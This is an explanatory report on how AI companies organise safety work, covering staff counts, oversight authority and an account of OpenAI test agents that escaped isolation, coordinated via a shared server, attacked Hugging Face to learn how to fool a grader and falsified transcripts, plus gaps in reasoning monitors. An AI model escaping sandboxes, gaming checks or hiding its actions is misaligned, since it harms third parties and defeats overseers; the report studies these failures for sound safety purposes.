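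The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some technologies make serious accidents almost inevitable. Their parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresees, which he called interactive complexity. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. An organisation running such a technology needs people on the spot who can improvise, because of the complexity, but also central control and strict procedures, because of the tight coupling. Perrow did not think an organisation could do both well.

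An AI developer faces both problems to some degree. A researcher watching a strange training run may understand it better than any central committee, so she needs the freedom to act. But when a company updates a model that hundreds of millions of people use, a fault reaches all of them at once, so someone has to control the update centrally. A company can make Perrow's dilemma less severe by loosening the coupling, for example by giving an update to 1 per cent of users first.

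### Who could stop the shuttle?

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was still in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of earlier flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance matter. Diane Vaughan had described the same process in her 1996 book on the loss of the shuttle Challenger and called it the normalisation of deviance.

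In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought NASA's organisation had contributed to the accident as much as the foam that hit the shuttle's wing. The managers of the shuttle programme were responsible for its schedule and costs, and could also waive its technical requirements. They had a screensaver that counted down to a deadline for the space station. NASA's safety staff depended on the programme for money and hardly spoke up during the flight.

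The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. It would decide which events counted as abnormal and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The reasoning applies well beyond spaceflight, because any manager with a deadline knows that enforcing a requirement will cause a delay, but only that waiving it might cause an accident. Most of the time the accident doesn't happen, which makes the next waiver easier to grant.

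Boeing's case is closer to embedded safety work. US law allowed some Boeing employees to certify parts of its aircraft on the regulator's behalf, while Boeing paid and supervised them. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived possible undue pressure, according to a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee. The committee was investigating two 737 MAX crashes that had killed 346 people. After the crashes, Boeing set up a product safety organisation and had its engineers report to its chief engineer. Many of them had previously reported to the heads of its business units.

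The new reporting lines did not make Boeing safe. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. No technical authority can inspect every bolt, so Boeing also needed workers and supervisors who would notice when bolts were missing.

### Three lines of defence

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes that AI companies adopt a model, already used by banks and many other businesses, that combines everyday responsibility with independent checks. The first line is the researchers and product teams, who create the risks and manage them day to day. The second is specialists in risk, compliance and safety, who set standards and advise and challenge the first line. The third is internal auditors, who check the work of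 both and report to the board, so that executives cannot easily suppress a bad result.

The gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters on its contractors' platforms shows what each line of defence might do. The engineers who built a platform would have to keep the filter on and send a test question through it after every change. Safety specialists would keep a list of every route to the model, forbid unfiltered routes without special permission, and ask why a busy platform had no records of blocked requests. An auditor might start from the company's computing bills, find a platform missing from the specialists' list, test its filter and report the result to the board.

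If each of the three lines of defence missed one gap in five, independently of the others, all three would miss fewer than one gap in a hundred (0.2³ = 0.008). In practice their mistakes are likely to overlap. For example, an auditor who tested only the platforms on the specialists' list would miss any platform the specialists had left out.

Schuett expected the three lines model to reveal risks that no one was handling and to help boards oversee executives, but acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence that it works. Banks had used the model, and in 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards said that it had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". The commission found that banks had blurred the responsibilities and that their risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. The EU's Code of Practice divides responsibility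 in a similar way, but it also requires enough resources, which addresses part of the commission's complaint.

### What staff inside technology companies report

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people who were trying to make AI products fairer or less harmful from inside 19 organisations on four continents. Companies mostly acted after outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Much of the work fell to individuals who volunteered on top of their normal jobs, and it counted for little in how their performance was measured. The interviewees wanted companies to build the work into product development, but with clear responsibilities and support from leadership.

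Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, based on 25 interviews with AI ethics workers in the technology industry. The interviewees' companies had ethics policies but often did not put them into practice. Product launches took priority, and the benefits of ethics work were hard to express in the metrics managers wanted. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the interviewees relied on to get things done. They had to persuade one product team after another, at some risk to their careers.

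Ordinary engineers may not take on the safety work left to them. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that many did not think the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were theirs to answer. Modern software combines parts written by different people, so whoever writes a part often cannot know how others will use it, and the people who use it did not build it. *It's about power* (Widder and colleagues, 2023) drew on a survey of 115 people who work on software and on 21 interviews. It found that even fairly powerful engineers often felt unable to resolve their ethical concerns, partly because they feared for their jobs.

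The studies suggest that telling employees to care about safety is not enough. But their samples are small, and people with grievances may have been more willing to talk. None measured whether products became safer under one arrangement or another. Most of the interviewees worked on issues such as bias, at many kinds of company, before frontier developers had thresholds for dangerous abilities. An employee who can point to a published threshold probably has a stronger case than one who can only appeal to a principle.

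### Teams of AI agents

Diffusion of responsibility may also affect AI systems that work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared single AI agents with cooperative teams of agents on software and consulting tasks. All the agents had already had alignment training. The teams behaved less safely, and diffusion of responsibility accounted for much of the difference. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it on.

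Naming one of the agents as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the rest. Letting the agents talk in a group or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues note that Naumov and Tao (2025), who studied a different form of diffusion of responsibility, had already found that giving a single agent authority over the outcome can prevent it.

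The result resembles the experience at GM, but it is very weak evidence about people. Language models learn from human writing and may have picked up human excuses from it, but they have no careers to protect or tired colleagues to avoid upsetting. An agent will probably take the role of safety lead seriously because its instructions tell it to, while a person with the same title may be ignored by colleagues. The study applies more directly to companies that hand their own engineering to teams of agents. A company that relies on everyone to check may get less checking than it expects if "everyone" includes thousands of agents.

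### David Robinson's case for the nuclear model

David Robinson thinks OpenAI's problems go deeper than how it is organised. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he was responsible for the safety reports behind 12 launches, and that he blames the company's culture more than any missing rule. He calls his colleagues smart and hard-working and does not accuse them of bad faith, but says that a company sprinting from one launch to the next cannot take enough care.

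Robinson's main argument is about what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He calls this trial and error, and writes that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He adds that these failures are growing in scale as the systems become more capable, and gives the Hugging Face break-in as an example.

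The argument can hold even if OpenAI is becoming more careful. Suppose the company halved the chance of a serious failure with each new generation of models, but the damage such a failure could do tripled. The expected damage would still rise by 50% with each generation (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow, careful planning should keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he writes. According to Constantin, OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The first three measures add layers of protection, as Robinson wants, but do not address his complaint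 about the pace. The last might, if OpenAI keeps its promise when a launch is due.

An obvious objection is that a nuclear plant changes slowly. Its engineers can list the ways a pump might fail and estimate the probability of each. A frontier developer may release a model with new abilities every couple of months, and the model's most serious faults may be ones nobody has thought to list. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that planning works best against predictable dangers, and that it is better to make small trials and learn from the errors when dangers are unpredictable. OpenAI's experience with its long-horizon model supports this view, since employees who used the model found failures that the company's tests had missed.

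But Wildavsky's advice depends on keeping errors small enough to survive. OpenAI could pause the long-horizon model because only its own staff had access. It could not have recalled a model whose weights had been stolen, or undone an attack that had spread to hospitals. SpaceX has blown up several uncrewed prototypes of its Starship rocket and learned from the failures, but it spent much longer on the capsule that carries people. An AI company could likewise experiment quickly in isolated systems and require slow approval before giving a model access to real ones. That would keep more of Robinson's proposal than his critics might expect, but it only works if those systems stay isolated.

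Extra layers can also fail together. Scott Sagan, who studied near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, warned that people may neglect a check because they expect the next layer to catch any mistake. They may also take greater risks because they feel protected. If an AI company monitors one model with another from the same family, both may miss the same problems. A backup is most useful when it works differently from the safeguard it supports, as when an AI monitor backs up a physical disconnection from the network.

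Finally, nuclear plants rely on outside inspection as well as culture. American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after Three Mile Island to inspect one another's plants and share lessons, so the industry had to learn from failure too. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at each plant. In 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The outside assessors now working inside OpenAI can observe daily work much as these inspectors do, but OpenAI invited them and they cannot shut anything down. Robinson's comparison therefore supports regulation at least as much as it supports a better culture.

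### What can be everyone's job

Spreading safety work helps most when the person doing a job can see the fault, knows how to fix it and has time to do so. For example, an engineer can check that a new coding agent has no passwords it doesn't need. A company should count the time she spends on this when it judges her performance, because Rakova's interviewees often got no credit for this kind of work. The engineer also needs a named person to tell about faults she can't fix, and that person must be required to respond.

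A product manager should not decide how much danger is acceptable when her own launch depends on the answer. Suppose a filter may miss no more than 1 per cent of requests for help with a biological weapon, and a week before the launch it is missing 3 per cent. The product team is best placed to improve the filter, but if its manager can raise the limit to 3 per cent, the limit won't stop the launch. Someone else has to control the limit and decide on any exceptions. That person needs a budget that the manager cannot cut and a direct route to the board.

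An independent authority need not be a large department. Having it approve every change to a chatbot's tone would be slow and expensive, and engineers would soon learn to work around it. The delay is easier to justify for the few dangers that could kill many people or do harm that nobody could undo. The authority's staff would still need to spend time with the teams that build the models, or they would approve safeguards they did not understand. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who must agree to a release, comes closer to such an authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise.

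## How much of an AI company works on safety?

About 4 per cent of OpenAI's employees had safety as their main job in mid-2026. No other frontier developer has a better-documented figure. When Altman predicted that OpenAI would mostly think about safety, he could have meant the share of staff with safety as their main job, the share of everyone's working time spent on it, or the share of people with authority to delay a release. The 4 per cent figure measures only the first of these.

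### An invented company of 5,000

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees. Of these, 200 work full-time on safety, and the other 4,800 spend 5 per cent of their time on it, or two hours in a 40-hour week. The full-time safety staff make up 4 per cent of employees. The others' safety work adds up to 240 full-time equivalents (4,800 × 0.05), for a total of 440, or 8.8 per cent of the company's working time.

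The amount of safety work therefore more than doubles when staff across the company spend some of their time on it, but nobody gains new authority. If only the chief executive and one safety officer can hold back a model, 0.04 per cent of the staff have that power, however much time the rest spend on safety.

The company in the example would have to be very different to work "mostly" on safety. The 4,800 would have to spend 48 per cent of their time on safety for it to take up even half of all working time. Fridman's weaker claim, that most employees would think about safety "at least to some degree", is already true of everyone in the example.

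The total also depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure. It would be 248 full-time equivalents at 1 per cent and 680 at 10 per cent. A real company would struggle to measure this share, because an engineer who spends a morning finding out why a chatbot gives wrong drug doses might record the time as safety, quality or ordinary repairs. Some specialist work also can't be done in scattered hours. Two hours a week is enough to check which passwords an AI agent has, but not to run a six-week laboratory study.

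### OpenAI's 200 safety staff

Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that about 200 people at the company worked on safety, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, an entry in live coverage of the trial between Elon Musk and Altman. The teams he listed included Safety Systems, Preparedness, alignment, Model Policy and others that carry out investigations, but not the security staff who protect the model weights.

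OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026, according to *OpenAI*, an organisation chart published by The Information (Palazzolo, 2026). Its safety staff therefore made up about 4.4 per cent of the company.

The share of OpenAI's staff who work on safety can fall even if none of them leave, because the company is growing. It had more than 3,000 employees in November 2025, according to an earlier version of the chart by Palazzolo and Muppidi (2025). In March 2026 it planned to grow to about 8,000 that year, mostly by hiring in product development, engineering, research and sales, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026). At that size, it would need about 356 safety staff to keep the share at 4.4 per cent. Some of the new researchers may well work on safety.

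An older estimate of OpenAI's safety staff is much lower. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, estimated in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) named ten who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman. Kokotajlo thought they were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. He had left OpenAI himself in April, but its spokesperson defended the company's safety record without giving a different number.

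Kokotajlo's count of 16 safety staff at OpenAI can't be compared directly with Kolter's count of 200 two years later. Kokotajlo counted people trying to make future AGI safe. He left out those who worked on current models, and they presumably make up much of Kolter's total. Some of the remaining 16 had also moved to other teams, where they could continue similar projects.

### Estimates for the other companies

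In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published what she called a rough estimate of the industry's safety staff in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives her total as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves around 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

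That remainder looks low. If OpenAI had 4,500 of the 11,000 employees, the other three companies had about 2.7 per cent of their staff on safety. Yet *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) reports that people who work on AI safety generally believe Anthropic devotes more of its resources to it than OpenAI does. They may be wrong, or the estimate may have included policy writers and investigators at OpenAI but mainly researchers elsewhere. Within weeks of Olson's column, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Counting all of them as safety staff would nearly double the combined figure for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

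Olson called the imbalance disturbing and described investment in safety roles as a rounding error compared with the money spent on making models more powerful. But a small share of staff can be enough if others act on their findings, as surgeons and ward nurses did in the hospitals with good infection-control programmes. Olson's figures don't measure whether product teams at AI companies do the same.

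*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses another measure, the share of a company's publications that deal with safety. Publications are easier to count than employees, but companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods for building stronger models secret, which can make safety's share look larger. If 100 safety researchers publish 50 papers and 900 capabilities researchers also publish 50, safety makes up half of the papers but only a tenth of the researchers. Google DeepMind's safety share looks smaller because the company also publishes a lot of natural science.

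### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveyed AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute asked how many full-time equivalent researchers and engineers were on each technical safety team. It told companies to count each person once, under their main team, and to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research.

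Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number in its survey response. It reported at least ten technical staff in a Safety Center that works on product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects without giving their sizes, although Kolter gave his total in court at about the same time. Anthropic named four areas of research "and more", Meta named two teams, and Google DeepMind left the answer blank. The other four companies in the index did not return the survey. One of them was xAI, where the institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team".

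The companies had little reason to answer. None of the 37 indicators on which the institute's experts graded them is a staffing figure.

The index is more informative about authority. The institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Altman could approve a launch even if all 200 of OpenAI's safety staff objected. Some of those staff can pause a suspicious training run under the company's 30-minute rule, so anyone counting the people with authority also has to specify what they can stop.

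### The computing promised to Superalignment

A safety team needs computing power as well as people, because its researchers have to train and test experimental models. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, called computing OpenAI's main expense. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem its new Superalignment team was meant to solve.

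Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to that. It had to rely on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 per cent. One of Fortune's sources said it could have meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the computing in the fourth. The share the New Yorker reported fits only the last of these, and OpenAI closed the team after less than a year.

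Even if OpenAI kept its promise, the team's share of the company's computing could have been small. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, and so had promised the team 20. If it used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 1,500 over the four years (100 + 200 + 400 + 800). The team's 20 units would be 1.3 per cent of that.

In the summer of 2024 OpenAI told US senators that it had meant the 20 per cent for safety work across the company rather than for one team. That promise is much easier to keep, because a company could fill most of a 20 per cent quota with monitoring alone. OpenAI's monitoring of its own models uses about a fifth as much computing as the activity it monitors. Monitoring is useful safety work, but it does not give alignment researchers computing for experiments.

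Salib thought the best explanation for the team's end was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. He rejected the possibility that the team had become unnecessary, because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable. The computing record supports the more modest conclusion that OpenAI's leaders may have believed in the danger and still given the processors to projects with nearer deadlines.

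More recent statements about compute are no easier to check. In August 2026, when OpenAI was slowing its training, Altman said it had "shifted a lot of compute", according to thezvi. Without a starting figure, outsiders cannot tell how much compute was shifted.

### Why 394 signatures are not 394 safety jobs

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*. It warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to control the speed of automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

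Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, and Willison gives a total of 1,324 a few days later. Korbak and colleagues, three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, say the signatories included 394 OpenAI employees. That is about 8.8 per cent of the company's staff at the time. The invented company's figure is also 8.8 per cent, but this is a coincidence, and the two figures measure different things.

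Employees who signed were concerned about the pace of AI research, but they did not necessarily work on safety. OpenAI's signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, who are responsible for building more capable models, as well as Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment in Preparedness. If OpenAI still had about 200 safety staff and all of them signed, about 194 other employees must have signed too, so concern extended well beyond the safety teams.

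Signing the petition probably took little courage. Senior executives had signed it, and OpenAI's own statement, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said that the world might at some point need to pace AI progress. Employees who did not sign may have missed the petition, disliked the idea of government involvement, or preferred not to take a public position. The petition therefore does not show how many employees worry about safety, let alone how many hours they spend on it.

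### What would make the figures comparable

The figures differ in what they cover as well as in size.

| Figure | Source | What it covers | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 16, down from about 30 | Kokotajlo, August 2024, in Goldman | OpenAI staff working on AGI safety | Staff working on current models |
| About 373 of more than 11,000 | Olson, March 2026, as summarised by Mentat | Full-time safety staff at four companies | Which jobs count as safety |
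| About 200 | Kolter, May 2026 | Several OpenAI teams, including policy and investigations | Size of each team, security staff |
| At least 10 | Z.ai, in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey | Technical staff working on product safety | Any longer-term research |
| 394 | Korbak and colleagues, 2026 | OpenAI employees who signed a petition | What jobs they do |

A broad definition of safety gives a higher count of safety staff than one limited to catastrophes, and companies also organise their teams differently. Google DeepMind can rely on security and child-safety staff elsewhere in Google, while Anthropic has to employ its own. Contractors who test a model or rate its answers may do a lot of safety work without appearing in any headcount. The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team shows that counting staff by team can be very unreliable.

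The institute's survey question would be a good basis for a common disclosure. Each company could state, for the same date, its total staff and the number whose main job is alignment, dangerous-capability testing, safeguards, investigations, security, behaviour policy or societal research. It could list contractors separately. Readers could then add up the jobs they count as safety work, whether they care only about catastrophic risk or take a broader view.

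To measure working time, a company could ask a random sample of employees to record their hours in an ordinary week and again in the week before a launch, using written examples of what counts as safety work. For computing, it could publish its total use over a given period and the shares that went to safety research, testing and monitoring. It should also name the posts that can delay a release and say how often their holders have done so, because outsiders would learn more from this than from a large count of safety staff whose advice may have gone unread.

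Companies might object that rivals could use staff numbers to recruit from small teams, or computing figures to guess at the next model. Percentages would reveal less than absolute figures, and an outside auditor could check the details in private. Publishing a number would also tempt managers to raise it by relabelling jobs as safety work. An accounting practice could partly address this. When a business changes how it defines a category, it recalculates the previous year's figure using the new definition, so that readers can see how much of the change is real.

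## What did the Hugging Face incident and the firings after it show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the attack, but the work either continued or soon resumed. In October, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, two of whom had helped investigate the attack. A dispute followed over whether employees could still speak freely about risks.

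### How the agents got out

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that OpenAI uses to measure how dangerous its models are. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, as is usual in such tests, and each agent was supposed to work alone without internet access. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

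OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the trouble to training in May, when agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. In the first note, on 12 May, an agent asked whether anyone had a missing file. By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. A month later agents gained an administrator's control of the server, and on 4 July they overloaded it until it stopped working. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the notes, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board.

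METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined what followed and found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the new board by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that many of these agents had exercises that were impossible to solve. They had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

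Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and copied four private collections of code. Some agents refused to take part. One hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

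Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, its security system uses AI to pick out real threats among routine alerts, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It announced the break-in three days later without knowing whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that when its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards against misuse blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on their own computers instead.

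OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's security staff to agents that were breaking into the company's own systems. The staff found Hugging Face passwords among the files the agents had stored. On 20 July the two companies compared findings, and OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack the next day.

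OpenAI took eight days from the start of the attack to raise the alert that led to its discovery, and that alert concerned a different target. By then, agents had been getting online without permission for 54 days, and at least one person had noticed.

### Four chances to stop

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team that OpenAI does not name saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not learn how significant this was |
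| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced the scanning to a hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of the software server | They rebuilt it and closed the known gaps, and tests resumed two days later |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of passwords and permissions | They began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

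The first warning seems not to have passed from one team to another. The people who saw it in May presumably worked close to the training runs, because most of the activity was there. They could see that agents were talking to one another, but the news did not reach the security leaders who had to decide in July what to do about the server.

The second warning was lost within the security response. On 27 June the on-call staff worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network, but eight days later the leaders of incident response still had not grasped that the board existed or why it mattered. Better contact between researchers and security staff would not have been enough to fix that.

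The decision on 27 June was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. Network scanning would be suspicious in an ordinary office, but it is expected in a hacking test. A security engineer would naturally check for an intruder, and there was none, though an alignment researcher might have asked why agents meant to work alone were cooperating. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its usual safety and security categories, and that recognising it can take expertise from several teams.

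Each of the main functions had also left a weakness for the agents to exploit:

- Evaluation staff ran a test that included tasks with no known solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.
- Alignment staff had not prevented training from rewarding bad habits. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that one training run may have reinforced agents' attempts to probe and exploit their environment.
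- Security staff had relied on a shared server, with a shared password, to supply agents that were meant to be isolated from one another.
- The monitors that read models' written reasoning covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these evaluations.

OpenAI calculates that its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible but somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June somebody received an alert and let the test continue. Monitors also need records that the agents cannot edit. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the agents' transcripts that it evaluated, in which an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command.

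These events give little support to either side in the dispute over central safety teams. The unnamed team in May was close enough to the models to notice the problem, but apparently had no reliable way to get the work stopped. The on-call staff in June could get the work stopped, but didn't understand enough to do so. The merger of OpenAI's safety and research teams became public on 10 July, the day before the attack. Agents had been getting online since May, so the merger cannot have caused the first failures, and at most may have distracted people during the later ones.

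Outsiders have not been able to examine why the warnings got lost. OpenAI's terms for METR excluded the company's own investigation and its plans for preventing another incident. In August OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs. In a letter on 9 September, US Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the company for a list of all cases in which its agents had escaped. Blumenthal (2026) quoted an unnamed OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If that is true, people may have let the June test continue partly because they had seen similar incidents cause no harm, as NASA's managers had with the foam.

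### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI disconnected the software server from its test environment within days and had stopped using the experimental model by the end of July. It later slowed other work, including its largest planned training run. The longer-term changes concern all four functions.

Agents doing risky work now run in stricter isolation, with two separate layers of control over their network access. OpenAI requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests where a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For models like Astra, the requirement also covers other work with tools. OpenAI is also expanding its use of training graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping, so that agents have an alternative to cheating when an exercise is impossible.

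OpenAI is writing clearer rules on when staff must pass a concern upwards, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. This is probably the most important change for this incident, and the least technical. Before July, it was apparently unclear who had the authority to make some of these decisions. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms, staff now have to show that an alarm is false to carry on, which reverses the presumption of 27 June.

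On 9 November OpenAI announced a central system for tracking and stopping the work its models do in research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system itself fails. The July clean-up shows why the company wanted it. OpenAI had reported by 23 July that it had shut down every job using the experimental family of models, but six days later it found another version still running. The system should make it much less likely that a running model is missed.

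A 35-second switch would not have helped on 27 June, because it shortens only the time after the decision to stop, and the on-call staff, who could have asked for the test to stop, advised against stopping it. The rules on escalation matter more, and they are harder for outsiders to check.

On 12 September Altman also publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as Korbak and two colleagues recall in their letter. They wrote the letter because OpenAI dismissed all three of them less than three weeks later.

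### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had helped lead its work on safety cases.

OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust its work depended on. It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It has not published details. After the three released their letter, the company repeated that a thorough investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing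 AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The three researchers describe different situations. Korbak says OpenAI told him in a meeting, not in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. When OpenAI explained the dismissals to Fortune, it did not connect them with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

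Wang says OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access so she could help with recruiting, and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. He says he discussed this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

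In their letter of 8 October to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, the three also deny several rumours. They say they did not leak information for a 1 September article in The Information about a technique that might make Astra harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their own attempts to agree limits on such techniques with other companies. They had also heard that colleagues suspected them over a memo to the board, but they say OpenAI never raised it with them.

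Both accounts could be largely true. The researchers write that they followed the norms of the time, and that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along. OpenAI writes that its policies were clear. An employee can follow a team's habits and still break a written rule, especially during an emergency, when everyone is sharing more than usual. Settling the dispute would require knowing what the written rules were in August and September, whether the three knew them, and whether their managers had approved what they did. OpenAI could publish the rules without revealing what the three had shared.

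It is hard to see why OpenAI would discover three such different problems, with METR, an inbox and cross-company talks, in the same week. Retaliation against safety staff would explain it. So would a single investigation, perhaps into the September leak, in which OpenAI searched the records of everyone with access to the information and found unrelated breaches. OpenAI has not said what prompted its investigation.

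OpenAI had faced similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He also said OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written a memo about the company's security. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* found no denial of his claims. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plans for erotic content in ChatGPT. The company accused her of sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm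 bells came from three different employees this week*.

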